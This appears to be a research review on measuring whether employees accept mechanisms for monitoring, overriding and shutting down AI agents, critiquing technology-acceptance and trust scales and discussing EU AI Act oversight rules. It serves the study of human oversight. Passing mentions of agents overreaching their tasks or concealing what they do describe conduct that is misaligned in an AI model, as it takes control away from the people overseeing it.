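# Measuring employee acceptance of AI monitoring, override and shutdown mechanisms

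## The mechanisms, the people who use them and the meaning of acceptance

Many companies that use AI systems give some employees mechanisms for monitoring, correcting and shutting down those systems. Employees' acceptance of these mechanisms matters because someone has to read the logs and press the stop button. Researchers in occupational psychology, human–computer interaction and AI safety study this acceptance through questionnaires, experiments and records of what employees do.

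Suppose a software developer at an insurance company works with a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, edits code, runs tests and issues commands by itself. A separate program, the monitor, records every command and forwards unusual ones to the security team. Most commands run immediately, but before a few of them, such as deleting a database table or releasing code to customers, the agent stops and the developer sees a prompt to approve or refuse the command. A button next to the prompt ends the session. The security team has a switch that turns the agent off for the whole company.

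Monitoring means recording and checking what an AI system does, here through the log, which the security team reads. In an override, a person refuses, reverses or corrects a single action, as when the developer refuses the deletion or restores a file that the agent changed. In a shutdown, a person stops the system entirely, either temporarily or permanently. The log, the prompt, the button, the switch and the company's rules about them are all oversight mechanisms.

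A person can also bypass the mechanism itself, by switching it off, ignoring it or working around it. The developer does this if she sets the prompt to approve everything automatically, or runs the agent from a private laptop that the monitor does not reach. Overrides and bypasses are opposites for a safety team, but a careless count could lump them together because both are, loosely, human interventions.

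### The same powers in law and theory

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains the same list of powers. Its current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply "high-risk" systems in a form that lets overseers monitor their operation, disregard, override or reverse their output, and stop them safely with a "stop" button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Because these requirements concern only what overseers are able to do, a company could meet them in full and still employ nobody who would press the button.

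These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

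It is also unclear whether the insurer's coding agent would ever fall under Article 14. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, workforce management, creditworthiness, life and health insurance pricing, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the Annex III areas. Writing ordinary software is not one of them, though ranking job applicants would fall under recruitment.

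*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. In it, overseers repeatedly observe a system, assess the risk, decide what to do, and then intervene or leave things alone. Monitoring succeeds when the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds when the overseer is able to act and a workable action is available at that moment. Being able to act depends on authority, skill, a correct understanding of the situation, coordination with colleagues and *willingness*, which in this framework includes tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility.

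Acceptance falls mostly under willingness, which override counts alone can't measure. If the log shows that the developer refused no commands for a month, she could have been reluctant to refuse, but she could also have lacked permission, missed the one bad command, or seen only good ones.

Override and shutdown both count as intervention in this framework. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a temporary change after which the system resumes its work, and excludes emergency shutdown and permanent reconfiguration. Its simplest example is a driver who halts automatic parking while a group of preschoolers walks past. By the definitions above, that pause is a short shutdown, so comparing results across studies requires checking what each one means by "intervention". Override and shutdown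 should also be kept separate because willingness to override is weak evidence of willingness to shut down. Refusing one command takes the developer a few seconds, while stopping the agent may lose her the afternoon's work.

### Three groups of staff

Some employees supervise an AI system. In the example, they are the developer at the prompt and the security analyst who reads the alerts. Supervising need not be a specialist's job. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who notes that overseers under the AI Act can be employees who use the system for their own work, or outsiders. The company that uses the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Acceptance requires this group to pay attention and occasionally to have the courage to say no.

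For other employees, the mechanism records their own use of AI. The log of an agent's commands may also contain the developer's instructions, working hours and mistakes. The same log serves monitoring when the security team reads it to check the agent, and worker surveillance when a manager reads it to judge the developer. A person may welcome the first use and resent the second.

The engineers who maintain the mechanism decide which commands trigger a prompt, keep the monitor running and deal with complaints about false alarms. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, where people watch patterns over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system, and from compliance oversight, where people enforce rules and contracts. The engineers come closest to systemic oversight, although they look after the monitor as well as the agent. Their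 acceptance deserves separate attention because they can weaken the mechanism for everybody by changing a single setting.

These groups overlap. Gaube and colleagues stress that their framework describes roles, and that one person can fill several. The developer both supervises the agent and appears in its log. If a researcher asks her in a questionnaire whether she is "comfortable with the monitor", she may answer as a supervisor thinking about extra work or as an employee thinking about her privacy, and the researcher will not know which. Averaging her answer with a maintainer's makes the result even harder to interpret.

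### Acceptance, trust and reliance

"Acceptance" has three meanings in this field: an attitude (a favourable judgement of the mechanism), an intention (a stated willingness to use it) and behaviour (actual use). The Theory of Planned Behavior, a standard psychological account that *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* applies to AI at work, treats attitudes as one influence on what people intend and then do. The technology-acceptance models that many employers borrow follow a similar path from belief to use. But favourable attitudes and intentions don't always lead to the intended behaviour. A developer may consider approval prompts sensible and intend to read each one, but click "approve" without reading by the fortieth prompt.

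*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on permissions for AI agents, shows how a single study can measure the different meanings of acceptance separately. Participants dealt with 18 agent actions, of which the task required 11 and the other 7 overreached. They then rated five statements from 1 to 7. Some concerned their experience of the interface, such as whether the process felt like hard work and whether they felt in control. One concerned intention, specifically whether they would be willing to use it for a real assistant. The software logged the actions, and at the end participants reviewed those that had run and marked each as fine, unwanted or uncertain. This review is valuable because a log alone cannot show whether a person wanted the actions she allowed.

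Much of the workplace evidence covers only attitudes. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, analysed written answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI in their work. They placed the answers on a five-level scale of AI autonomy. At the third level, AI may act, but the result takes effect only after the developer signs off. At the fourth, AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it. The insurer's agent operates at the third level for deleting tables and roughly at the fourth for everything else.

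Most of the developers accepted AI that produced work under their oversight. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less inclined to let AI act on it for them, and those who found a task demanding were more inclined to hand over decisions. These findings are close to this report's subject, but the questions were about the role of AI rather than any particular prompt, log or stop button. The researchers invited 8,000 developers and kept only those who wrote substantive answers, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

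Trust is a belief that a system, a mechanism or an employer will do what one depends on it to do. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, or letting the system act, whatever one believes about it. The developer can distrust the agent and still rely on it because her deadline is tomorrow. She can also trust the agent but distrust the monitor, or trust both but distrust the manager who has access to the log. A question about "trust in AI" therefore doesn't measure her reliance on the agent or her trust in the manager.

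A short questionnaire about trust is unlikely to be a good substitute for logs of whether people check. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 chatbot users how far they trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked before acting on them. The correlation was .01, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 would mean a perfect linear decrease in checking as trust rose. The 95% confidence interval ran from −.15 to .17, which is evidence against a strong trade-off, but a weak one remains possible. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −.12. The evidence is limited because each belief or habit was measured with a single question, most respondents were students, and checking was self-reported.

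Trust may also vary too much from task to task for one overall rating to capture it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an AI agent for five everyday tasks and rate it after each one on scales from 1 to 5. When the agent sent an email to a professor, average trust fell to 3.10 and the wish to have the agent ask first rose to 4.65. A check of files for a graded assignment had higher stakes but did not produce the same reaction. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students reacted to the email because they could not undo it and other people would see it. This is plausible, but with one email task and 20 students it is still a hypothesis. Students also regretted actions that the agent had taken without a preview, even when they rated the output as successful, so a measure of satisfaction with results would miss this regret.

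Less checking is not always a failure, either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) asked people about times when they had barely evaluated an AI assistant's work, and whether this could sometimes be useful or appropriate. At the insurer, a developer who skims harmless formatting changes but reads every deletion carefully may be doing what the security team wants. Scoring logged behaviour therefore requires a standard for how closely each action should have been checked.

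### How a survey scale works

Logs don't directly record attitudes and beliefs, so researchers infer them from survey answers. An item is one question or statement, such as Pyae's "I prefer to confirm or approve the chatbot's actions before it does anything automatically". A survey scale combines several items into a score, which is meant to reflect an unobserved attitude or belief, called a construct. If people's answers to some items rise and fall together, those items form a factor, and researchers take this as a sign of one underlying construct. For example, in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, Grassini (2023) started with five items about the influence of AI on people's lives, careers and humanity, dropped one that was only weakly related to the others, and found that the remaining four formed a single factor.

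Reliability is the consistency of a scale's scores, across its items or over time. When Pyae combined four questions, on checking, refining, correcting and approving, into one score, its reliability was .68, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct. A scale built for one purpose may not be valid for another. For example, the workplace scale nearest to monitoring, "AI process vigilance", is designed to measure preoccupation with delegated work outside working hours. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built it to study rumination and poor recovery from work, and used it to survey 642 hybrid employees in *When AI works, employees worry*. Its four dimensions are keeping track of progress, concern about output quality, anticipation of errors and a sense of lost control.

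An employee with a high score might read alerts very carefully, or she might be exhausted and about to mute them. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone. They would need criterion validity, meaning evidence that the score predicts an outcome that matters, such as logged overrides of bad commands.

### No dedicated scale so far

There is little direct research. Four searches on 6 December 2026 (two of the preprint server arXiv, one of the biomedical database PubMed and one of the open web) found no published, validated scale of employees' acceptance of monitoring, override and shutdown together. A company may have an unpublished one, and the searches may have missed a scale under an unexpected name. Still, Pochampally and colleagues found a similar, narrower gap. They wrote their own items because no existing instrument captured people's wish to approve individual actions.

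Related scales measure attitudes to AI itself. Gnambs (2025) offers nine items on AI in work, healthcare and education, tested on 1,083 people in Germany. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) introduces the AGAWA scale and compares it with older questionnaires about robots, reworded to refer to artificial agents. An item about feeling nervous while standing in front of a robot had to be dropped because it could not be adapted. Replacing "AI" with "the stop button" in a general attitude scale would cause the same problem, since an item about whether AI will benefit humanity has no sensible counterpart for a button.

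*Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare* also suggests that oversight and shared control may be a partly separate dimension of acceptance. Items about keeping doctors in charge, such as a preference for joint review by AI and physician, fitted poorly into their intended subscales. Several of the subscales had only modest reliability, so the misfit could partly be noise, and the respondents were patients. If the result holds for employees, a safety team could not infer its staff's acceptance of the prompt, the log or the switch from how much they like the agent.

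## Technology-acceptance models applied to oversight

Many of the questions that employers ask about new tools come from the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) and the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). Both models suit software that helps people with their own work. They fit a stop button badly because it mostly serves a different purpose, though some of their parts are worth keeping.

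### From beliefs to use

TAM dates from 1989. Davis, in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, observed that hardly anyone had validated the questionnaires then in use, and developed scales for two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is a person's belief that a system would improve her own job performance. Perceived ease of use is her belief that using it would take little effort. In a simple form, the model is three equations:

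usefulness = a × ease of use + error

intention = b₁ × usefulness + b₂ × ease of use + error

use = c × intention + error

Researchers estimate the weights a, b₁, b₂ and c from data, and the error terms stand for everything the model leaves out. Ease of use affects intention both directly and through usefulness, because people tend to find a tool more useful when it is easy to use. Its total effect on intention is b₂ + a × b₁. Some versions also place attitude between the beliefs and the intention.

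Davis found that ease of use correlated .45 with current use and .59 with future use, and that usefulness correlated more strongly with both. These correlations are substantial, but participants reported their own current use and predicted their own future use.

By 2003, at least eight competing models of this kind had 32 constructs between them. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) merged them into UTAUT, which has four main beliefs or perceived conditions plus intention. The sample items below come from *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (Wolfe, Price and colleagues, 2025), which adapts UTAUT to AI at work. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 7.

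| Construct | Meaning | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The tool helps me do my job (TAM's usefulness) | "Using AI increases my productivity" |
| Effort expectancy | The tool is easy to use (TAM's ease of use) | "I find AI easy to use" |
| Social influence | People who matter to me think I should use it | "People who are important to me think that I should use AI" |
| Facilitating conditions | My employer and its technology support my using it | "I have the resources necessary to use AI" |
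| Behavioural intention | I plan to use it | "I intend to use AI in the next month" |

The equations are similar to TAM's, except that facilitating conditions affect use directly:

intention = b₁ × performance expectancy + b₂ × effort expectancy + b₃ × social influence + error

use = c₁ × intention + c₂ × facilitating conditions + error

Gender, age, experience and voluntariness (how free people are to decline to use the system) each affect some of the weights. For example, b₃ is larger when an employer requires people to use the system.

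Venkatesh and colleagues compared the models using data from four organisations, surveyed three times over six months. The eight older models explained between 17% and 53% of the variance in how firmly people intended to use the technology. UTAUT explained 69%, and 70% in two further organisations. These results are impressive for a questionnaire, but they cover only intentions.

### Surveys of employees and AI

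In *Navigating workplace AI adoption*, Nguyen, Watson and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test of the path from belief to intention. They surveyed 1,224 working adults in the United States, recruiting 1,047 through the research platform Prolific and 177 through social media advertisements. They added trust in AI to TAM's two beliefs and modelled attitude as the link between these beliefs and intention.

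In the larger sample, a one-point difference in trust went with a .56-point difference in attitude, both on five-point scales, with the other beliefs held constant. The figure was .42 for usefulness and .19 for ease of use. A one-point difference in attitude went with a .30-point difference in intention. Multiplying each belief's figure by .30 gives its indirect effect on intention through attitude, which is about .17 for trust, .13 for usefulness and .06 for ease of use.

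Trust and usefulness had similar indirect effects in the smaller sample (.22 and .13), while the effect of ease of use was not statistically significant. With 177 people, this is weak evidence that ease of use doesn't matter. Ease of use strongly predicted usefulness in both samples, so it may work mainly by making AI seem useful.

There are two problems with treating these numbers as evidence of what causes behaviour. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so those who already planned to use AI may have rated it more useful because of that plan. Nguyen and colleagues also did not measure actual use. Attitude and intention were hard to tell apart in the smaller sample, where a standard measure of overlap between two scales reached .91, just above the usual limit of .90. Asking people whether they like a tool and whether they plan to use it may therefore partly measure the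 same thing.

Wolfe and colleagues had a larger sample, 2,257 professionals at one multinational consulting firm, but they compared groups of staff and did not test how beliefs lead to use. AI use differed somewhat by seniority, with 50% of consultants using it compared with 70% of directors. Attitudes also differed by experience, seniority and region, most consistently for anxiety, but these differences were all small.

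Their correlations still give a rough check on the model. Usefulness correlated .64 with attitude but only .30 with intention, or 9% of the variance in intention. The intention scale was the least reliable of the eight, at .63, and low reliability makes correlations look weaker than they are. The correlation with intention may also be low because only people who already used AI received these questions. If nearly all of them planned to continue, their answers would have varied little.

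Excluding non-users, as Wolfe and colleagues did with 1,001 people, would be a serious mistake in a study of oversight. They reasoned that people without experience of AI had no basis for answering. By that reasoning, only people who had pressed a stop button would receive a questionnaire about it. The survey would miss everyone who should have pressed the button but didn't, and at the insurance company it might reach only three developers.

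Employees' trust in their employer barely predicted their intention to adopt AI in a doctoral dissertation by Musau (2026). *The Influence Battle* surveyed 297 US employees who used AI at work or worked for a company that planned to introduce it. Organisational trust, meaning trust in the competence, integrity and goodwill of top management, had a standardised weight of .021 (p = .642) on intention, compared with −.378 for perceived risk and .330 for social influence. The whole model explained 44% of the variance in intention.

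This is weaker evidence against a role for organisational trust than it looks. Trust correlated with intention (.22), and people who trusted management more saw less risk in AI (−.30). Trust in management may make AI feel less risky, in which case trust would add little to a model that already includes perceived risk. Musau did not test that path. About two thirds of the respondents were managers or executives, so the sample provides little evidence about junior staff.

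More importantly, the question was about adopting AI. A developer needs little goodwill from top management to start using a coding agent, but she needs a lot if she stops the agent on the day of a release because of what turns out to be a false alarm. Organisational trust could therefore matter for shutdown but not for adoption, though the data can't show whether it does.

Social influence also weakened the effect of perceived risk. Based on Musau's estimates, the weight of perceived risk is roughly −.52 for someone whose social influence score is one standard deviation below average, and −.24 for someone one standard deviation above it. An employer trying to increase adoption would welcome this, but a safety team might worry that colleagues' enthusiasm is weakening a justified concern.

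A borrowed scale may also leave out a question that matters for oversight. Musau removed from the risk scale the statement that the AI system could produce incorrect outcomes or errors, because answers to it were slightly too weakly related to the rest of the scale to meet a statistical cut-off. Removing such items is normal practice, but the possibility of errors is a large part of why anyone needs an override, and a team that reused the shortened scale would no longer be asking about it.

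Shorter scales that draw on both models have the same narrow focus. The AGAWA scale from *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* has four items: whether companies that use generative AI will gain an advantage, whether they should use it as extensively as possible, whether it will support the respondent's own work, and whether using it raises moral objections. Among 296 Polish students, its reliability was .80 and it correlated .57 with how often they said they used generative AI. It seems a reasonable quick measure of enthusiasm for AI at work, but it can't show whether someone who wants AI used as extensively as possible wants a stop button on every agent or on none.

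### Four items rewritten for a stop button

The obvious remedy is to keep the items and replace "AI" with the mechanism. The examples below show the result for four standard items from the version by Wolfe and colleagues, when the insurance company's developer has to answer them about the button that ends her agent's session.

Technology-acceptance scales can understate how much employees value a stop button. When the scale is adapted, the item "Using AI enables me to accomplish tasks more quickly" becomes "Using the stop button enables me to accomplish tasks more quickly". An employee should disagree, since stopping the agent may set her work back by an afternoon, but she may also think the button is essential. The technology acceptance model (TAM) defines usefulness as a benefit to the user's own job performance, while the benefit of stopping an agent before it deletes customer records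 goes mostly to the customers and the company. Another item in the same scale, "If I use the stop button, I will increase my chances of getting a raise", has the same problem.

The usefulness score falls further when the button is rarely needed. If the agent needs stopping only once a year, a developer who rates the button from daily experience will rate it low, as they would a fire extinguisher.

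Adapting the technology-acceptance item "I find AI easy to use" to oversight gives "I find the stop button easy to use". Nearly everybody will agree, because it is one click, so the item can't separate those who would stop the agent from those who wouldn't. It also doesn't cover the hard parts, which are recognising that something is wrong, deciding that it is wrong enough to stop the agent, and cleaning up the half-finished work afterwards.

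The social item, "People who are important to me think that I should use the stop button", doesn't specify a situation. An employee's manager would surely want her to use the button if the agent is destroying data, but not if it is just slow. The manager might also praise the button at the safety training and complain when it delays a release. To answer on a scale from 1 to 7, the employee has to average over these cases, and the researcher can't see how she weighs them.

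The survey item "I intend to use the stop button in the next month" measures something close to the opposite of what a safety team wants, because a developer who agrees either expects the agent to fail or plans to stop it regardless. A developer who disagrees may be ready to press the button but not expect to need it. The intention that matters is what a developer would do if the agent began deleting files that nobody had asked it to touch.

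Rewording the items would fix part of this, for example by naming the situation or asking about benefits to customers. But the low usefulness score would remain, because it follows from how TAM defines usefulness. A team that applied TAM faithfully would conclude that staff don't accept the button, and might try to make it more helpful for their daily work, which is not its purpose.

### Compulsory use

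Both models treat use as something that people choose. Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, pointed out that the evidence for usefulness and ease of use came mainly from settings where adoption was voluntary. They expected the relationships to be different where an employer mandates the technology. UTAUT partly allows for this by letting voluntariness change the weights of its predictors. But compulsion also affects the outcome, because if everyone must use a system, recorded use differs little between people and there is little variation for their beliefs to predict.

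When employees have to use a system, high use may hide dislike. *Understanding technology acceptance in a mandatory environment*, a literature review, warns that in such cases neither intention nor usage fully shows how people feel about the system. Feelings can also change after launch. In *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology*, stockbrokers who had to use a new system came to see it more negatively over time. A survey in the first month would have overstated their long-term acceptance.

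The influence of social pressure may fade as users gain experience. Venkatesh and colleagues report that in an extended version of TAM, the opinions of people important to the user mattered only where use was mandatory, and only among users with little experience of the system. If the same holds for oversight, a manager's endorsement could increase acceptance of a new approval prompt at first but have little effect six months later. That is a reason to repeat a survey, though nobody has shown this pattern for approval prompts.

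Using an oversight mechanism can be partly compulsory and partly discretionary. A developer can't continue without answering an approval prompt, so her use of it, as the technology acceptance model (TAM) defines use, is 100%. But she can choose whether to read the command before approving it, because nobody can easily check. Company rules may also require her to press the stop button in some situations, but she has to judge whether she is in one. Acceptance questions are most informative about these discretionary parts. Asking whether she intends to use the prompt is pointless because she has to use it, while asking how often she approves a command without reading it at least concerns something she controls.

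### Tools that protect rather than help

Oversight mechanisms are more like antivirus and anti-spyware software than like email or word processors, since they produce nothing when all goes well. Dinev and Hu (2007), in *The Centrality of Awareness in the Formation of User Behavioral Intention toward Protective Information Technologies*, found that awareness of the threat strongly predicted people's intention to use protective software. Perceived ease of use, one of TAM's two original beliefs, did not significantly predict it.

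At the insurance company, this would suggest asking whether the developer knows what a coding agent can do wrong before asking whether she likes the button. The result about ease of use may apply less well here, because people can install protective software once and forget about it, whereas the developer sees the approval prompt forty times a day and small annoyances add up.

Liang and Xue (2009) argued in *Avoidance of Information Technology Threats*, a theoretical paper, that avoiding a threat is a different process from adopting a helpful tool. In their account, people first judge how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. If they perceive a threat, they consider whether a safeguard would work, how much time, money or effort it would take, and whether they are able to use it. A favourable assessment motivates them to act. People who feel threatened but see no workable safeguard may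 deal with the feeling instead, for example by telling themselves that nothing will happen.

This account explains use of the stop button better than TAM. A developer can value the button because the harm it could prevent is severe, even if it never speeds up her work. The account also distinguishes between reasons for not pressing it. She may think that data loss is unlikely, that the agent has already done the damage, that stopping it isn't worth losing an afternoon, or that she isn't competent to judge. Each reason needs a different remedy, and a single low usefulness score would not show which one applies.

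The theory still needs adapting because it was designed for cases where people mostly protect their own computers and data, whereas the developer protects other people's. The burden of stopping falls on her, but she may bear little of the harm if she doesn't, so even an accurate judgement of the threat may not persuade her to stop. A questionnaire would have to cover responsibility as well as danger.

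### Reported use and logged use

Most of the AI surveys above measure intention but not use, and AGAWA relies on self-reported use. Researchers noticed the weakness of self-reports early, and *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* tested TAM with an objective measure of email use. Turner and colleagues (2010) later reviewed such evidence systematically in *Does the Technology Acceptance Model Predict Actual Use?* They found that intention tended to correlate with actual use, but beliefs about usefulness and ease of use did so less consistently. Some weakening is expected because these beliefs are further from behaviour in the model, but it still makes them a less reliable basis than intention for predicting behaviour.

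Logs would solve the self-report problem for email, where more use generally means more acceptance. For a stop button the count is ambiguous, just as the developer's month without refusals was, because it also depends on how often the agent goes wrong:

stops = faulty sessions × share of those stopped + sound sessions × share of those stopped

Suppose two developers each run 1,000 sessions, two of which are faulty. The first developer stops only the two faulty sessions. The second misses both and stops ten sound ones. The technology acceptance model (TAM) usually measures acceptance by how often people use a tool, so by that measure the second developer accepts the stop button five times as much, even though a safety team would much prefer the first.

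The team wants to predict the share of faulty sessions that employees stop, and to keep the share of sound sessions they stop low. A simple count of use measures neither share. Even with perfect logs, somebody has to determine which sessions were faulty, and because only two in a thousand are, many employees will not encounter one during a study. A weak correlation between survey scores and stops could then mean that the survey is poor, or that almost nobody had the chance to act on their answers. Asking about use "in the next month" does not solve this problem.

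### What is worth keeping

Defenders of the models fairly point out that researchers can modify them. UTAUT itself combines older models, and later researchers have extended both it and TAM. Nguyen and colleagues added trust, and Musau added perceived risk. Wolfe and colleagues restored attitude, anxiety and self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can do a task), all of which UTAUT's designers had left out. A team could likewise add awareness of threats, benefits to others and responsibility.

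Some existing items can also be adapted from using AI to stopping it with little change. Wolfe and colleagues include "I hesitate to use AI for fear of making mistakes I cannot correct". Rewritten as "I hesitate to stop the agent for fear of causing damage I cannot correct", it describes a real reason why someone might not press the stop button. Their item about having a specific person available for help also applies, because a developer who stops an agent in the middle of a database change may need help quickly.

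Ease of use is worth measuring if the questions cover the whole task. Dinev and Hu's result is a reason not to assume that it matters, but a shutdown that leaves files in a mess is hard to use in a way that affects the developer's decision. It would be useful to ask how easily the developer can tell what the agent is doing and restore its work after a false alarm.

Social influence is probably the most promising part of these models for oversight. It was one of the two strong predictors in Musau's survey, and stopping a colleague's agent is more public than opening a chatbot. The survey items need to describe a situation, though. "My manager would support me if I stopped the agent and it turned out to be a false alarm" is much more informative than asking whether important people favour the stop button. The size of the effect is unknown, since Musau's figure concerns adopting AI and social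 pressure could just as easily discourage employees from stopping an agent.

After all these changes, little of the original content remains beyond the general sequence from beliefs to intention to behaviour and a few good items. These are a useful starting point for writing questions. But the published figures, such as UTAUT's 70%, were obtained with the original questions about ordinary software, so a team that rewrites the items can't claim them for the new version.

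### Accepting AI and wanting human control

If people who accept AI less want more human control, a reversed general acceptance score might serve as a measure of support for oversight. This can be checked with data from *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, for which Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked about acceptance and desired human control separately. They surveyed representative samples of the Swiss public, 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, about seven decisions such as granting a loan, choosing job applicants and releasing a prisoner.

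Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision. They also chose the best way to make it: AI alone, AI with a human who always checks and intervenes if necessary, a human with advice from AI, or a human alone. Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30% between the surveys, and the share choosing a human alone rose from 18% to 26%.

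The two questions measure related but different attitudes. In 2023, 52% of answers to one rated a decision by AI as rather or completely unacceptable, while 73% of answers to the other gave AI some part in the decision. Many people evidently objected to AI deciding but were content to have it involved under human control. Using the acceptance score alone would have classified them as opponents of AI.

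The details also weaken the case for reading a wish for human control as support for oversight mechanisms. Baumann and colleagues describe a growing demand for human oversight, but support for the option closest to the insurer's arrangement, in which AI decides and a human checks, fell from 30% to 26%. The share who wanted no AI in the decision grew instead. Someone who wants AI kept out altogether may be a very alert overseer, or may resent supervising a system that she thinks should not be there.

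These respondents were members of the public, and the second survey is more than three years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about employees who work with coding agents today. The separation of the questions is still worth copying. A survey of employees should also ask those who want a human to check the AI's decisions whether they are willing to do the checking themselves, which the Swiss respondents were not asked.

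## Trust and complacency scales

Employees' trust in an AI system and their attitude toward checking probably both influence whether they check its work. Psychologists have scales for each. Trust scales are much more common, but a trust score is hard to act on without knowing what the respondent was trusting and whether that trust was justified.

### Twelve statements about a system

The best-known measure is the Trust in Automation Scale. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it for the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) and published it in a journal in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is deceptive".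 Many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

Jian and colleagues developed their questionnaire from people's judgments of words, whereas earlier questionnaires had followed their designers' theories of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each of 138 words had to do with trust, and added some more by describing trust in their own words. Another 120 people rated how closely the remaining 96 words related to trust or to distrust. Other participants then judged how similar pairs of words were, and the researchers based the questionnaire's 12 statements on the resulting clusters.

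Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because words that scored high for trust almost always scored low for distrust (the correlations were about −.95). But this finding is about what English words mean, and a person can still hold both attitudes towards the same system. The developer at the insurance company may be confident that her agent writes sound code and still be wary of it whenever it accesses the customer database.

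The scale has other weaknesses. In *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for human–robot interaction, expert reviewers point out that participants rated words, while the finished scale consists of statements. The developers did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings, so an average above the midpoint is weak evidence that staff trust a system.

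Users of the scale also tend to change it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undo the validation. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI make such changes, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". A safety team that used "the approval prompt" instead would be changing the scale even more.

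### Testing the scale on AI

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the full scale in two online studies, each with 270 people in the United States. Each participant read a short description of one AI application and rated it. In the first study, the application was a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing phone plans or a medical diagnosis app, and it had performed either well or badly. The assistant that performed badly, for instance, had recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data. The second study varied the application's integrity and replaced the medical app with a flight-booking app. The assistant that lacked integrity listed sponsored plans first without telling the customer.

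In all six comparisons, the average trust score was 1.6 to 2.3 points higher for the better system, a large gap on a seven-point scale. Scores also tended to be higher among people who generally trust machines, although in the first study this held consistently only for systems that performed well. Scores were mostly unrelated to how much people trust other people.

McGrath and colleagues found two factors, one made up of the trust items and one of the distrust items. The item "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both factors in the first study but fitted better with distrust in the second. They still averaged all 12 items into a single score because the items together had a reliability of .94. Scharowski and colleagues instead argue for measuring trust and distrust separately. In their preregistered experiment, 1,485 people rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A one-factor model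 fitted the data poorly, and only a two-factor model was acceptable.

The two teams' data agree fairly well, so their dispute is mostly about scoring. High reliability doesn't show that the scale measures a single factor, since a scale made of two closely related factors can also be highly reliable. However, McGrath and colleagues note that the second factor could be an artefact of negative wording. A safety team would still do better to report two scores, because doing so takes no extra work and wariness in a supervisor may be useful in a way that a lack of confidence is not.

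Twelve questions are too many to ask after every task, so McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item short form:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant"
- "The AI assistant is reliable"
- "I can trust the AI assistant"

Two further studies of the phone-plan assistant, with 182 and 180 people, tested the short form. Half of each sample completed the short form and half completed the full scale. The short form had a reliability of .97. Its scores for the good and bad assistants differed by 2.6 points when performance varied and by 2.4 when integrity varied, compared with 1.6 points both times on the full scale.

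Short-form scores also predicted intentions, which McGrath and colleagues measured with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Together with age, education, gender, general trust and the version of the assistant, the scores explained 85% and 88% of the variance in intentions. Figures that high are somewhat suspect, because agreeing that one can trust an assistant is nearly the same as agreeing, a moment later, that one would follow its advice. Nobody in these studies used an assistant, and McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour. The intention statements are also limited as a measure of oversight, because a person who intends to follow a recommendation may or may not intend to check it first.

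The short form has no items on distrust or integrity. It still detected the hidden sponsorship, but a low score wouldn't show whether people thought the assistant was incompetent or dishonest. A safety team worried that an agent might conceal what it is doing may most need a discarded item such as "The system behaves in an underhanded manner."

### Trust in what?

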